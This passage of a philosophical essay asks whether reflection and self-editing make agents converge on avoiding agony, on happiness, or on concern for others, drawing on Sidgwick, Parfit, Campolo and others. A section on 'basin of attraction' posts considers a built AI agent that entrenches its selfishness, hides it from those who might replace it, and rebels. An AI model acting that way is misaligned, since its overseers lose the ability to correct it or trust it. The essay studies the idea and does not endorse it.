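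Under this principle, all agents who will hate agony when it comes have a reason to avoid it, however much their other motives differ. But they may not act on that reason. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people often neglect future pain because it is "foreseen but not fore felt". Most of them would stop neglecting it if they imagined it accurately, but Sidgwick doubted that everyone would, and Sobel accepts this. If agents can edit themselves, the principle also needs limits, because otherwise it would give Ruth a reason tonight to serve whatever desires she installs tomorrow, including cruel ones. Sobel recognises this difficulty in cases where a person expects to become vicious, but sets those cases aside.

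### A coherent eccentric

Sharon Street, who also described the coherent Caligula, argues that a fully coherent man who didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would be making no mistake. Richard Chappell summarises and then criticises her defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street first considers a man who starts to care about Tuesday's pain once Tuesday begins. His aims conflict, because on Monday he schemes to keep his appointment with the surgeon and on Tuesday he tries to escape. She therefore imagines a man with the same attitude to Tuesday's pain all week, whom Chappell calls Indy. On Tuesdays Indy feels detached from his pain, as a Buddhist monk might when walking on hot coals, so he doesn't really suffer from it. Described this way, his choice of a Tuesday operation seems much less crazy.

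Chappell objects that this makes Indy quite ordinary. Indy wants to avoid suffering, so he schedules pain for the days when it won't make him suffer. Even without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. Chappell proposes a better test, in which Indy chooses between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. The test must ensure that he would really suffer on Tuesday, for example by convincing him at the time that it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

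The test removes what made Indy seem reasonable, but it doesn't prove that he is wrong to choose Tuesday. Chappell relies on the intuition that this choice is irrational, and Street can reply that it is merely very odd. Which of them is right matters less for the question of convergence. If the man who chooses Tuesday is possible, and would keep his attitude after thinking about it, he is a counterexample to the claim that reflection leads every feeling agent to avoid its own future agony. Such agents would be rare, at least among animals, because a creature that ignored a seventh of its future injuries would tend to leave fewer descendants.

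### Whether "pain is bad" says anything

In the passages that Sobel quotes, Parfit says that it is bad to have a sensation one dislikes, but that the sensation is not bad in itself. He also says that nobody has a reason to like or dislike a sensation, so people who love cold showers or can't bear the squeak of chalk are not mistaken. But if pain is whatever sensation an agent dislikes, the claim that all agents dislike pain is true only by definition.

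Pain asymbolia is a useful test. People with this rare condition, which can follow damage to a part of the brain called the insula, say that they feel pain but don't mind it. Some smile when a doctor pricks them, and leave their hand where it is. The philosopher Nikola Grahek took such cases to show that feeling pain and minding it are separable. Colin Klein, another philosopher, suggests that these patients have stopped caring about their bodies more generally, since some of them don't react to threats either. On both accounts, a person can recognise a sensation as pain and have no wish for it to stop. How much the claim about pain says therefore depends on what "pain" means:

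| Meaning of "pain" | Is it true that every agent who feels pain wants to avoid it? |
|---|---|
| A certain kind of sensation | No, if people with asymbolia feel it |
| A sensation the agent dislikes now | Almost true by definition, but only about the present moment |
| A sensation the agent will dislike later | A substantial claim, and false of the man who ignores Tuesdays |

In *Hedonic Value* (1998), Rachels thinks that unpleasantness is part of the experience itself, rather than a matter of the person wanting it to stop. On this view, severe pain gives the person feeling it evidence that it is bad, so "pain is bad" states something they have discovered. Parfit takes an opposing view in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, where he denies that pleasure and pain are two distinctive kinds of experience. The pleasures of quenching a thirst and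 solving a puzzle, for example, don't obviously share any feeling. Pain asymbolia, in which patients say they feel pain but don't mind it, doesn't settle the dispute, because Rachels can say that these patients have the sensation without its unpleasantness.

An agent that feels nothing has no pain to avoid on either account. Its program might contain a number labelled "pain" and choose actions that keep the number low, but if an engineer reversed the sign, the machine would pursue damage just as steadily. It could also learn everything scientists know about pain without those facts giving it a reason to change its goals. The argument from agony therefore applies only to agents that can feel.

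An agent that can edit itself might also stop disliking pain. Sobel quotes Parfit's remark that the desire not to be in agony can be fulfilled either by losing the sensation or by ceasing to dislike it. People can rarely manage the second, but Ruth could do it in an evening. She would have to be careful, because someone who doesn't mind burns may leave her hand on the stove. A cautious edit might let her dislike damage enough to pull away but never enough to be in agony. If Dev made the same edit, they would both have escaped agony by choice, but the edit would not have brought their other motives any closer together.

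### The case for happiness

Sidgwick made the classic appeal to reflection in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). People often seem to want knowledge, beauty, freedom and virtue for their own sake. But Sidgwick thought that when they "sit down in a cool hour" (Joseph Butler's phrase), they can justify the importance they give these things only by the happiness they bring to conscious beings. He added that common sense praises them roughly in proportion to how much happiness they produce. If he is right, careful reflection should lead people with very different interests to the same final goal.

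It's easy to accept that art is worthless without anyone to enjoy it, but this doesn't show that only the enjoyment has value. A duet needs both singers, and the fact that it fails without one of them doesn't show that one singer produces all the music. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever see them. He doesn't value it, and he can't think of any lifeless object he would value apart from people and their experiences. But he also gives little value to an experience of beauty or discovery that has nothing real behind it, because he thinks full value requires both the experience and something real.

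Sidgwick's appeal also depends on what his readers find when they reflect, and many careful readers have reflected and disagreed with him. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu tries to argue for hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good, without relying on such intuitions. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, he agrees that hedonism is counterintuitive but argues that most moral intuitions don't deserve trust.

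He starts from moral disagreement. At the end of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus's son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a small part of a happy ending. Modern readers are horrified. Sinhababu thinks that moral facts are objective, so at least one side in every moral disagreement is wrong, and there has been so much disagreement in history that a great many moral beliefs must be false. The usual ways of forming them must therefore be unreliable. Ruth can't exempt herself just because she has found no errors in her own beliefs. She can infer from other people's errors that her own beliefs are unreliable too, just as she can infer that she has an appendix from what surgeons have found in other people.

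The one exception Sinhababu finds is phenomenal introspection, attending to an experience to find out what it is like. It can make mistakes, as vision can, but even people who are very sceptical of it agree that someone in serious pain can usually tell. Sinhababu argues that a person can notice that a pleasure is good in the same way that she can notice, when looking at a lemon, that her experience of yellow is bright. He thinks people who believe that sexual pleasure is bad are relying on guilt or disgust, which he regards as unreliable. He also answers the objection that evolution shaped moral beliefs without regard to their truth. He argues that creatures that misjudged their own experiences would have perceived the world badly and died sooner, so evolution favoured accurate introspection, and the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of it.

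Whether reflection favours seeking happiness depends largely on what introspection reveals about pleasure. Joe Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, considers the view that goodness is distinct from pleasure and can't be reduced to anything in the natural world. On that view, direct acquaintance with pleasure doesn't reveal that it is good, because how an experience feels is a natural property. Sinhababu could say instead that goodness is part of how pleasure feels, as brightness is part of how lemon yellow looks. Introspection could then detect goodness, but "pleasure is good" would be a description of a feeling. Ruth could accept that description and still ask why she should give up her novel to have more of the feeling.

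Hedonism's claim that only pleasure is good has weaker support than the claim that pleasure is good. On Sinhababu's account, introspection produces no judgments about the value of anything outside experience, so it can't reveal that friendship or knowledge lacks value. His case against other values rests on the argument from disagreement, and he asks people to doubt those values, not to deny them. He also assumes that moral disagreement always involves error. A constructivist can reply that Ruth and Dev value different things without either of them being wrong.

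Even if the argument fully succeeds, it only shows which moral beliefs to keep, not which motivations. Ruth could stop believing that a finished novel has moral value and still want to finish hers.

### Wanting things outside one's own head

A more radical argument for happiness is that nobody has ever wanted anything else. Every choice takes place in the chooser's head, the argument goes, so what she really wants must be in her head too, such as a feeling of satisfaction. If so, reflection would only need to make her aware of this.

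Nate Soares answers with a story about a robot that collects stamps. When offered a choice of trinkets, it always picks whichever will leave it with the most stamps. Some philosophers discover that it runs on a computer and has no direct access to its collection, only to a model of the world that it builds from its sensors. They conclude that it must really be trying to raise a stamp counter in its memory. Then someone finds the counter and offers the robot either one real stamp or an increase of ten on the counter. It takes the stamp. The philosophers decide that it must get a hidden reward for refusing the increase. When it refuses a much bigger increase too, they conclude that the hidden reward must be bigger than they thought.

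They mistakenly suppose that the robot contains a small agent that can affect the counter but not the world. The program predicts how many stamps each action will lead to and picks the action that leads to the most. It needs a model to do this, but it ranks the outcomes that the model represents. Soares thinks people make the same error when they say that a mother who leaps in front of a car to save her child must have done it for the pleasure of leaping.

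The story shows that an agent can want something outside its head, but not that people do, because Soares decides what his robot wants. A programmer could also build a robot that prefers the counter and would wirehead at the first opportunity. Finding out what a particular agent wants requires offering it the feeling and the thing separately.

The futurist Greg Stock once predicted to Yudkowsky that pills would soon provide the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them, which surprised Stock. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that discovery makes him happy, but he compares it to taking an ibuprofen while writing a blog post. Less pain is a consequence he values, but it may not be his only reason for taking the ibuprofen, or even the main one. Reducing all value to happiness would require happiness to be the only reason for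 every decision, not just one of the reasons. He also counts freedom among his final goals, so it matters to him whether people got where they are by their own efforts.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that Yudkowsky must value discovery because valuing it makes him happy. This assumes a hidden reward, as in the stamp story, and no choice Yudkowsky could make would count against it. His refusal is only one person's, and it doesn't show what he would want after centuries of self-editing. But it is some evidence that a person can fully understand the offer and still turn it down.

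Another commenter pointed out, as Sidgwick had, that people who seek only happiness tend to end up less happy than people who seek something they think is better. Suppose Dev cares only about his own happiness and finds that he would be happier if he loved astronomy for its own sake. He then has a good reason to install that love. Once he has it, he wants to know about the stars, and he may refuse an edit that would make him a little happier but ignorant. Wanting only happiness is then not even a fixed point for him. It could be one for an agent that can raise its own mood directly, because such an agent doesn't need astronomy to be happy.

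### How money becomes an end

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill described how people acquire final goals. He observed that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people want it for what it buys. But after years in which money has regularly led to pleasure and security, many of them want to have it more than to spend it, and this desire can grow while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill thought that the love of power, fame and virtue can develop in the same way.

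If Ruth now wants money for its own sake, she will count losing it as bad, as she would with any final goal, even after she remembers where the wish came from. Suppose that editing the wish away would raise her happiness by 2 units and reduce her savings by 4, and that she gives a weight *w* to savings and 1 − *w* to happiness. By the weights she has tonight, she gains 2(1 − *w*) from the edit and loses 4*w*, so she should make it only if *w* is below 1/3. At 0.2 she gains 1.6 and loses 0.8, so she makes the edit. At 0.5 she gains 1 and loses 2, so she keeps the wish. She would therefore remove a weak attachment to money but keep a strong one, unless she also has a second-order desire to be rid of it.

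Mill didn't want people to lose all their acquired ends. He said that money, once someone wants it for itself, has become a part of her happiness. He also thought that people should learn to love virtue for its own sake, because everyone is happier when they do. But his defence keeps virtue as an end by stretching the meaning of "happiness". If the word covers everything a person wants for itself, we learn very little from the claim that only happiness survives reflection.

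Reflection is less likely to stop someone caring about a friend for his own sake than to stop them wanting money for its own sake. A woman may first spend time with a neighbour because he is funny, and ten years later want him to do well even if he moves abroad and never makes her laugh again. Remembering how the friendship started probably won't convince her that she has been making a mistake.

### Whether happiness is a proxy too

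Brian Tomasik sees a danger in correcting motives by tracing them back to their original purpose. Evolution gave animals rewarding feelings because those feelings tended to go with survival and reproduction, so in that sense happiness is a proxy for genetic fitness, just as money is a proxy for happiness. If reflection should replace every proxy with what it stands for, an ideally reflective person would give up happiness and devote herself to copying her genes. She might not be able to stop there, since she could also ask what the physical processes that produced her genes tend towards, such as increasing entropy. Tomasik finds this conclusion concerning. He doesn't care about spreading his genes, and he prefers to ask what his present self would come to want after learning and experiencing more.

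Someone who wants to stop at happiness, rather than go on to genetic fitness, can answer that Ruth should judge her motives by her own reasons for adopting them, not by why they evolved. She started saving because she thought money would make her life better, so she can judge her saving by that aim. She never decided to enjoy food in order to spread her genes. But this answer also implies that many motives besides happiness aren't mere proxies. A small child is curious and loves her mother long before she has any plan to be happy, so these motives didn't begin as her means to happiness either. If Ruth corrected her proxies by her own reasons, she would probably lose some of her love of money and still have several final goals.

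### Agony alone, or only happiness

The arguments about pain support the fairly weak conclusion that the wish to avoid one's own agony is widely stable. Most agents that can suffer and care about their own future would either keep this wish or remove their capacity for agony altogether. They may give the wish different weights, and may accept agony for the sake of something else. Friedrich Nietzsche looks like an exception, since he celebrated suffering and, as *Attitudes to Suffering* (2020) explains, attacked a morality of compassion that seemed to aim at abolishing it. If he would have accepted a painless way to the same strength and depth, he valued suffering for what it produced. Otherwise he wanted suffering itself, and he would be a more worrying counterexample than the imaginary man who is indifferent to agony on Tuesdays, because Nietzsche was a real person.

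The wish to avoid agony may be stable but not an attractor, because nothing here would give that wish to an agent that started out indifferent to its future pain.

The strong conclusion that only happiness would survive requires every agent to give up every other final goal. Sidgwick's appeal would have to persuade people like Yudkowsky, and Sinhababu's argument would have to change what people want as well as what they believe. A rule for revising motives according to their origins would have to keep happiness but discard curiosity and love. That much agreement seems unlikely unless the agents start out caring about little besides happiness, or adopt a rule for revising their goals that already favours it.

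## Whether reflection leads from self-interest to helping others

Ruth has now booked her anaesthetist. A man she will never meet is having the same operation that day, and nobody has booked an anaesthetist for him. She knows that his agony would feel the same as hers. Even if she still dislikes her own agony after careful reflection, that alone doesn't give her a reason to spend ten minutes on the phone booking one for him.

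Philosophers have long tried to derive concern for others from self-interest. Michele Campolo, who writes about ethics and AI, attempts this in *With Enough Knowledge, Any Conscious Agent Acts Morally* (2025). He claims that for any conscious agent, there is some knowledge that would make it act morally.

Campolo defines a conscious agent as one that has good and bad feelings, can tell what it does from what happens to it, and can change its behaviour because of what it knows. Knowledge comes from experience and from reasoning about experience, so it includes knowing what pain is like. His standard for moral conduct is fairly low. The agent has to take other beings' experiences into account, be fairly impartial between them, and avoid things that almost everyone would recognise as very bad, such as killing crowds of people for fun. But it must do so because of its own reasoning. Campolo gives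 the example of Alice, a four-year-old who doesn't qualify because she behaves well only because she can't bear to see her strict parents upset.

### From reward to concern

Campolo's argument starts with an agent that has only reflexes and repeats whatever feels good. As the agent learns, good reasoning is also reinforced, because true beliefs help with most tasks. For example, a caveman called Argh throws two stones at a wall and makes his tool from the tougher one. In time he learns which of his tests to trust and acts on their results, which is roughly what Campolo means by acting rationally.

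Campolo argues that a rational agent will sooner or later examine itself and notice that very good and very bad experiences seize its attention, stay in its memory and seem to call for action. When it realises that it could one day feel far worse than it ever has, it will try to prevent this. Most people would accept the argument so far, since it recommends only prudence, though the man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays would not. Campolo then adds that extreme experiences seem important to such an agent whoever has them. An agent that knows what agony is like, and knows that others can feel it, will therefore want to prevent theirs too.

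He supports this last premise with two cases. In the first, Ruth learns that she will soon suffer badly unless she presses a button. She can take as long as she likes to decide, feels no fear in the meantime, and knows that she wouldn't afterwards think the suffering had been worth it. In the second, the suffering will be a stranger's, and Ruth will feel no guilt, pity or sadistic pleasure if she doesn't press the button. Campolo hopes his readers would press both buttons. Ruth isn't in pain when she makes either decision, so he thinks she makes both by reasoning from what she knows about suffering. Any rational conscious agent could presumably reason the same way.

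However, Ruth loses nothing by pressing the second button, so she would press it even if she gave a stranger's suffering only a thousandth of the weight she gives her own. If pressing instead caused her 1 unit of suffering and spared the stranger 100 units, she would weigh a gain of 0.1 against a loss of 1 and would not press. With impartial concern, she would press whenever it spared the stranger more than 1 unit. Readers who would press both buttons have therefore shown only that they give strangers' suffering some weight.

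Sympathy is also hard to remove from the case. Ruth may know that she will feel no pity afterwards, but she has spent her whole life among people, and this affects what seems important to her now. Campolo accepts that the cases prove nothing. He thinks they suggest that the judgment doesn't depend on a peculiarly human emotion, but human readers can't easily test that.

### Betting that others matter

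Campolo also considers agents who reach other conclusions. If fully rational agents cared most about something like piling up sand, he would expect some human philosophy to have argued for it convincingly, and none has. He offers a wager to nihilists, who think nothing matters. For example, a nihilist might be 99 per cent sure of her view and give 1 per cent probability to the view that suffering matters, on which pressing the stranger's button is worth 100. If nihilism is true, her choice makes no difference. Pressing therefore has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 = 1, while not pressing has an expected value of 0. Pressing would have the higher expected value as long as she gave the view that suffering matters any probability above zero.

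The same wager may not give an egoist reason to press, because she thinks her own welfare matters. Suppose pressing would lower her welfare by 1 and spare the stranger a loss of 10, and let *p* be the probability she gives to impartial morality. Pressing has a net gain of 9 if morality is right and a loss of 1 if egoism is right, so she should press only if 9*p* is more than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above 10 per cent. An egoist whose *p* is lower can decline. Any egoist can also deny that a loss on one view is comparable to a loss on the other.

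In a follow-up essay, Campolo imagines a device that lets an agent temporarily have anyone else's experiences. An egoist might say that she only ever has her own experiences, so she need only care about those. Campolo guesses that after trying enough other lives she would find the impartial view better grounded, since good experiences feel better than bad ones for everybody. That might well happen to many people. But an egoist could also use the device to learn exactly how bad Dev's toothache was, disconnect, and be pleased that she no longer felt it.

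Agents might also have different built-in biases and go on disagreeing however much they knew. Campolo replies that a self-modifying agent has to ask whether its own biases are better than others it could install. If it thinks they are, it has admitted that biases can be compared, so the disagreement isn't hopeless. If it thinks they aren't, it should still allow that it may be mistaken, and choose the biases that morality would favour.

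The first half of that reply doesn't work. Gandhi and a paperclip maximiser could each compare the two sets of biases and prefer their own, so both could rank the options without sharing a ranking.

### The stamp collector and the wanton

A commenter challenged Campolo with the example of a stamp-collecting machine much like Soares's robot, but with a perfectly accurate model of the world. It could know all about suffering and still keep collecting stamps. Campolo answered that such a machine isn't a conscious agent, and that knowledge doesn't seem to affect its behaviour the way it affects a conscious agent's. He argued that a conscious stamp collector would eventually ask why it was collecting stamps, and whether anything was worth doing, and would end up acting morally.

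This reply could make the claim true by definition, if every agent that stays selfish or obsessed is judged to lack the right connection between knowledge and action. Campolo says that if he is wrong, he has probably drawn the line between conscious agents and everything else in the wrong place. He also calls the argument speculative and expects agents that start out selfish to need more time, experience or guidance. He allows that some agents may understand morality and still not care about it, and that knowledge may never be enough without something like empathy.

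Agents who don't care about doing what is right are a problem even for philosophers who connect moral judgment closely with motivation. Zarpentine discusses Michael Smith's principle that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Under that principle, an irrational agent could judge an act right without being motivated to do it. Smith is optimistic that people could reach a moral consensus but, as Zarpentine notes, he leaves the question open.

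Campolo thinks self-modification would help with motivation. An agent that only occasionally acts on its judgments about what is important might, on one of those occasions, edit itself to act on them more often. Suppose that each evening there is a 5 per cent chance that Ruth acts on her judgment when she uses her editing kit. The chance that she does so at least once in 90 evenings is 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or about 99 per cent. But on the other evenings she acts on some other motive, and out of laziness or greed she could use the kit to weaken her judgment. Campolo's argument requires Ruth to plan less well when she acts on those motives than when she acts on her judgment, which is plausible for hunger but less so for ambition.

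A later essay of his describes how an agent might come to be governed by its judgment. It begins with one of Frankfurt's wantons, which has no preference about which of its desires moves it. Each force acting on the wanton, such as an emotion or a habit, gives every available action a score, and the wanton takes the action with the highest total. One of these forces is its sense of what is worth doing, which it informs by reasoning. For example, an animal searching a maze for food might come across water. Hunger gives 5 points to searching and thirst gives 3 to drinking, so without reasoning it would keep searching. If it reasons that it may not find water again and adds 6 points to drinking, drinking's total rises to 9, and it drinks.

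An animal with more general powers of reasoning could apply them to itself. It would notice that several forces move it, and ask whether it might be wrong about what is worth doing. Campolo expects it to conclude that following reliable reasoning is more worthwhile than following instinct. It would then prefer one of these forces to the others, so it would no longer be a wanton.

The wanton becomes a *moral* agent only because Campolo assumes, as he openly acknowledges, that agents of this kind, given enough knowledge and reasoning, agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing. A wanton that concluded that its own pleasure was most worth pursuing could follow the same steps and become a principled egoist. The account may fairly describe how a person comes to be guided by reflection, but it doesn't add to the evidence that reflection makes people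 kind.

### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick thought it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than anyone else's. He also thought a rational being should aim at good in general, as far as she can bring it about, not just at some part of it. Together these principles imply that Ruth should phone for the stranger.

Sidgwick also saw how an egoist could avoid this conclusion. If Ruth says that her happiness is good, full stop, he can ask why it should be better than Dev's just because it is hers. But if she says only that *she* ought to pursue her own happiness, she has made no claim about what is good for the universe, and he admitted he had no argument that would persuade her. She can deny that the universe's point of view has authority over her own. Sidgwick thought the difference between one person and another was real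 and fundamental, so he couldn't dismiss her denial as confused. He was left with two principles that both seemed rational but sometimes conflicted.

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to show that reason favours impartial concern for others over egoism. Evolution easily explains why egoism seems compelling, because ancestors who put themselves and their families first tended to leave more descendants, so its appeal is poor evidence that it is true. Evolution has much more difficulty explaining why anyone would believe that a distant stranger's good is as important as her own, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer attribute that belief to reason. In an earlier book, Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that carries people further than they meant to go. People who have to justify their conduct to their neighbours learn to give reasons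 that don't mention themselves, and may later find no good place to stop applying them.

The argument from evolution works best against someone who believes that egoism is *true*. An egoist who wants her own happiness without claiming that egoism is true can accept the evolutionary account of her ancestors and remain an egoist. She can also give her neighbours impartial reasons without believing them, and so avoid being led by reasoning to impartial concern. Singer suggested in 2015 that superintelligent beings might do the most good they could without any special effort by their designers, but only if there is some merit in the argument that better reasoners are better at taking an impartial view.

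### Later selves and other people

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel compared caring about other people with caring about one's own future. Ruth can book an anaesthetist to prevent pain next month without feeling any of it tonight. She only has to recognise that next month is as real as tonight. Nagel thought that an altruist similarly recognises that she is one person among others who are equally real. When Dev stands on Ruth's foot, she thinks he has a reason to move, as well as wanting him to. If her pain gives him a reason because it is pain, and not because it is hers, then she has the same kind of reason to move when she is standing on his foot.

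A consistent egoist can give up her complaint. She will still want Dev to move, and may push him, but she won't claim that her pain gives him a reason to move. She can even adopt the universal principle that everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain. This principle treats her and Dev alike, and she can accept it while imagining herself as one person among others. But it gives her no reason to get off Dev's foot if she steps on his. Nagel needs the further premise that what counts as a reason from the impersonal standpoint must count as one for everybody. He later accepted that some reasons depend on whose life or projects are involved.

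Parfit questioned the boundary between people. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines that surgeons divide his brain and put the halves into two bodies, and that both people who wake up seem to remember his life. He can't be both of them, because they are two people, and nothing makes one a better candidate than the other. But what has happened to him doesn't seem nearly as bad as ordinary death. Parfit concludes that people should care about psychological connection in survival, such as shared memories, intentions and character, rather than identity itself. This connection comes in degrees and may weaken over a long life. He wrote that after he accepted this, he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's lives.

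Ruth could accept all of Parfit's account without coming to care more about other people. At first she gives a weight of 1 to herself at eighty and 0 to Dev. She then decides that she will be only weakly connected to her eighty-year-old self, and cuts that self's weight to 0.3. The gap between the two weights has narrowed from 1 to 0.3, but Dev's is still 0. She saves less for her old age and gives him none of the money. To reach Parfit's attitude, she also needs the premise that the concern she withdraws from her later self should go to other people.

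Sidgwick asked why a person who need not sacrifice anything for others should give up a present pleasure for her future self. Parfit used this question to argue that egoism is an unstable compromise, because it requires impartiality between times but not between persons. That seems a good point, but Ruth can make her position more uniform either by caring about everybody or by caring only about tonight, and uniformity gives her no more reason to choose caring about everybody.

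### Korsgaard on public reasons

Korsgaard's argument from valuing one's own rational capacity to valuing everyone's faces the familiar objection that Ruth may value her capacity because it is hers. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tries to answer it by denying that reasons can be private. She adapts Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language that only one person could understand. If a stranger calls Ruth's name in the street, she can't hear it as mere noise. She can walk on as before, but now she is ignoring him. Similarly, Korsgaard thinks, someone who understands a victim's plea to stop has already begun to treat it as a reason.

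The egoist can agree that people can understand each other's reasons, but deny that understanding them means sharing them. A chess player knows why her opponent wants to take her queen, and uses that knowledge to keep it. Korsgaard could reply that the players share a deeper reason to respect each other as people who act for reasons. That may be true of most players, but she can't assume it here because it is what she was trying to prove.

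### Caligula

Street's ideally coherent Caligula comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who introduced him in 1999 in a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. This Caligula is a harder case than the egoist because he wants other people to suffer as an end in itself. Parfit's doubts about personal identity don't affect Caligula's main aim, because that aim isn't his own good.

He also passes the other tests. He has no false beliefs about his victims, and he imagines their pain vividly because he enjoys the thought of it. His plans are consistent. If someone asks him to universalise his principle, he can accept that anyone with his values would have the same reasons as he does, and protect himself against them. He even partly agrees with Campolo that agony is important whoever has it, but he wants more of it. He would not press the second button, and he would pay to have it removed.

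Campolo would say that Caligula must be missing some knowledge. He thinks nobody who knew everything about good and bad feelings could consider a world where everyone is always depressed better than one full of flourishing people, other things being equal. When critics bring up people who behave antisocially, he asks what the worst person they can imagine would do after a week of the worst experiences humans have ever had, one after another. Many people would surely be changed by that week. But Campolo himself raises the possibility that such a person would use the experience to do even worse things, and Caligula might do that.

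Gibbard stipulates that his Caligula is coherent as he is. Real cruelty often depends on fear or a false grievance, which better information might correct, so the example is very weak evidence about how many cruel people would stay cruel after reflection. But if such a Caligula is possible at all, coherence and full information don't guarantee kindness, and anyone who expects every feeling agent to become kind needs a further premise about what feeling agents are like.

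### A tipping point

All these arguments are meant to give an egoist a reason to change. The forum post *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* begins with an agent that already cares about others and considers what would happen to its remaining selfishness. It distinguishes agents that somebody built from evolved agents, which evolution made to care about themselves for their own sake. A spider's web exists for the spider's benefit and has no defence against the spider tearing it. By analogy, the post argues, a built agent that mostly cares about its makers and knows that its design may be faulty would regard any self-interest beyond what its work requires as a flaw, and would remove it or let its makers do so.

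In the comments, the post's author asks why a slightly selfish agent would want to become more selfish, since that would require an ideal by which it wasn't selfish enough. Another commenter thinks an agent with mixed motives would be at least as likely to entrench its selfishness, and hide it from anyone who might replace the agent, as to reduce it. The author then accepts that there may be a tipping point. A slightly selfish agent would correct itself, but one that had picked up enough selfishness from human writing might reject the argument and rebel.

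The theorem about realistic agents suggests that neither would change. Suppose Ruth gives a weight of 0.1 to her own welfare and 0.9 to other people's. A holiday would be worth 20 to her, and spending the week volunteering would be worth 2 to others. By her weights, the holiday scores 2 and volunteering scores 1.8, so she goes on holiday. If she deleted her self-concern, she would volunteer instead, which is worse by her current weights, so she keeps her self-concern. A mostly unselfish mixture is therefore as much a fixed point as any other goal.

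There can be a tipping point only if the agent also cares about what its motives are. Suppose it gives weight *s* to its own welfare and 1 − *s* to its concern for others. Suppose also that removing its selfishness is worth 1 according to its concern for others, but would lower its own welfare by 4. It removes its selfishness when 1 − *s* is greater than 4*s*, or when *s* is below 0.2.

| Weight on its own welfare | Value of being unselfish | Loss to itself | Decision |
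|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Removes its selfishness |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Indifferent |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Keeps it |

Below the threshold, every agent becomes wholly unselfish. Above it, agents stay as they are unless they also have an ideal of selfishness to move towards. Without that second ideal, complete unselfishness is the only attractor, and a large range of selfish states are fixed points.

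A follow-up post, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, lists first that the agent must be willing to update whatever it uses to rank outcomes. A realistic agent with settled goals isn't willing to do this. A commenter elsewhere adds that an agent that loves human flourishing can correct its ideas about what flourishing involves, but an agent mistakenly given a slightly different goal would defend that goal.

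Even if the edit goes as planned, the agent ends up devoted to its makers. A machine built by a tyrant would serve him more faithfully after removing its selfishness, so this kind of unselfishness is not impartial concern. Ruth has no makers, so if she wants to be less selfish, the ideal has to come from her own second-order desires.

### Care from vulnerability

A very different route starts from an agent's need to stay alive. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the facts that living things are part of a world that can damage them and that they will die unless they keep acting to prevent it. The paper treats death as a terminal state, in which nothing the agent does makes any difference. An agent that wants to avoid terminal states for as long as possible, in a world it can't fully predict, should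 try to stay able to reach many possible futures. This ability is called empowerment.

In the simplest case, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that an agent's actions can reliably bring about. An agent that can reliably reach eight outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. In a terminal state, every action has the same result, so the agent has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Suppose Ruth and Dev are stranded on an island, and Dev has broken his leg. Ruth can reach eight outcomes alone. While she nurses him she can reach only four, but once he recovers they can sail a boat together and reach 32. Her empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2 and then rises to 5. She will leave him on the beach if she looks only a few days ahead, but nurse him if she looks further. Christov-Moore and colleagues think that long-lived agents who depend on each other would often be in Ruth's position, and that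 those who act alone may be stuck with a second-best strategy.

This resembles the models of cooperation for gain, and it makes Dev useful to Ruth without making her care about him for his own sake. But the paper also suggests that the boundary of the self can move. A vulnerable agent doesn't fully control even its own body, so control alone can't separate it from its surroundings. Its model of itself may grow to include whatever is reliable and coordinated with it, even other agents. This might help explain why social animals quickly identify with those who imitate them or move in time with them. If Ruth's model of herself grew to include Dev, his broken leg would matter to her somewhat as her own would.

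Such an expansion favours people already close to Ruth. A stranger on another island may be in just as much pain, but nothing he does is coordinated with her. Wanting Dev to have options also differs from wanting him to be happy, since she could protect all his choices while he was miserable. Christov-Moore and colleagues claim only that embodiment *can* lead to care for others. They outline how researchers might study this with learning agents but don't report an experiment.

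An agent with an editing kit could also make itself less vulnerable. If Ruth could grow a new leg overnight, or restore herself from a copy after drowning, she would need Dev much less. She would keep looking after him if she had already come to care about him for his own sake, because his recovery would be one of her final goals. If she had only wanted help sailing the boat, she might learn to sail it alone and stop looking after him.

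## Studies of people: which motives they would change and whether deliberation unites them

Nobody has an editing kit like Ruth's, but researchers can ask people what they would do with one, and doctors have met a few patients who came close to having one. The nearest everyday equivalent is a pill that improves a single trait. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) report four studies in which they asked young, healthy people whether they would take such pills.

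### A pill for kindness

Riis and colleagues first had people rate how fundamental various traits are to a person's identity. Mind Hacks' blog post *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists 19 of them in order. Reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness ranked lowest, while mood, self-confidence and empathy were near the top and kindness was first. The more fundamental a trait seemed, the less people wanted a pill to enhance it, so they were much more willing to take one for concentration than for social ease. The worry they mentioned most was that they would no longer be authentic. Moral disapproval doesn't explain their reluctance. People who found an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legalised, but the researchers found that this didn't predict whether they would take it themselves.

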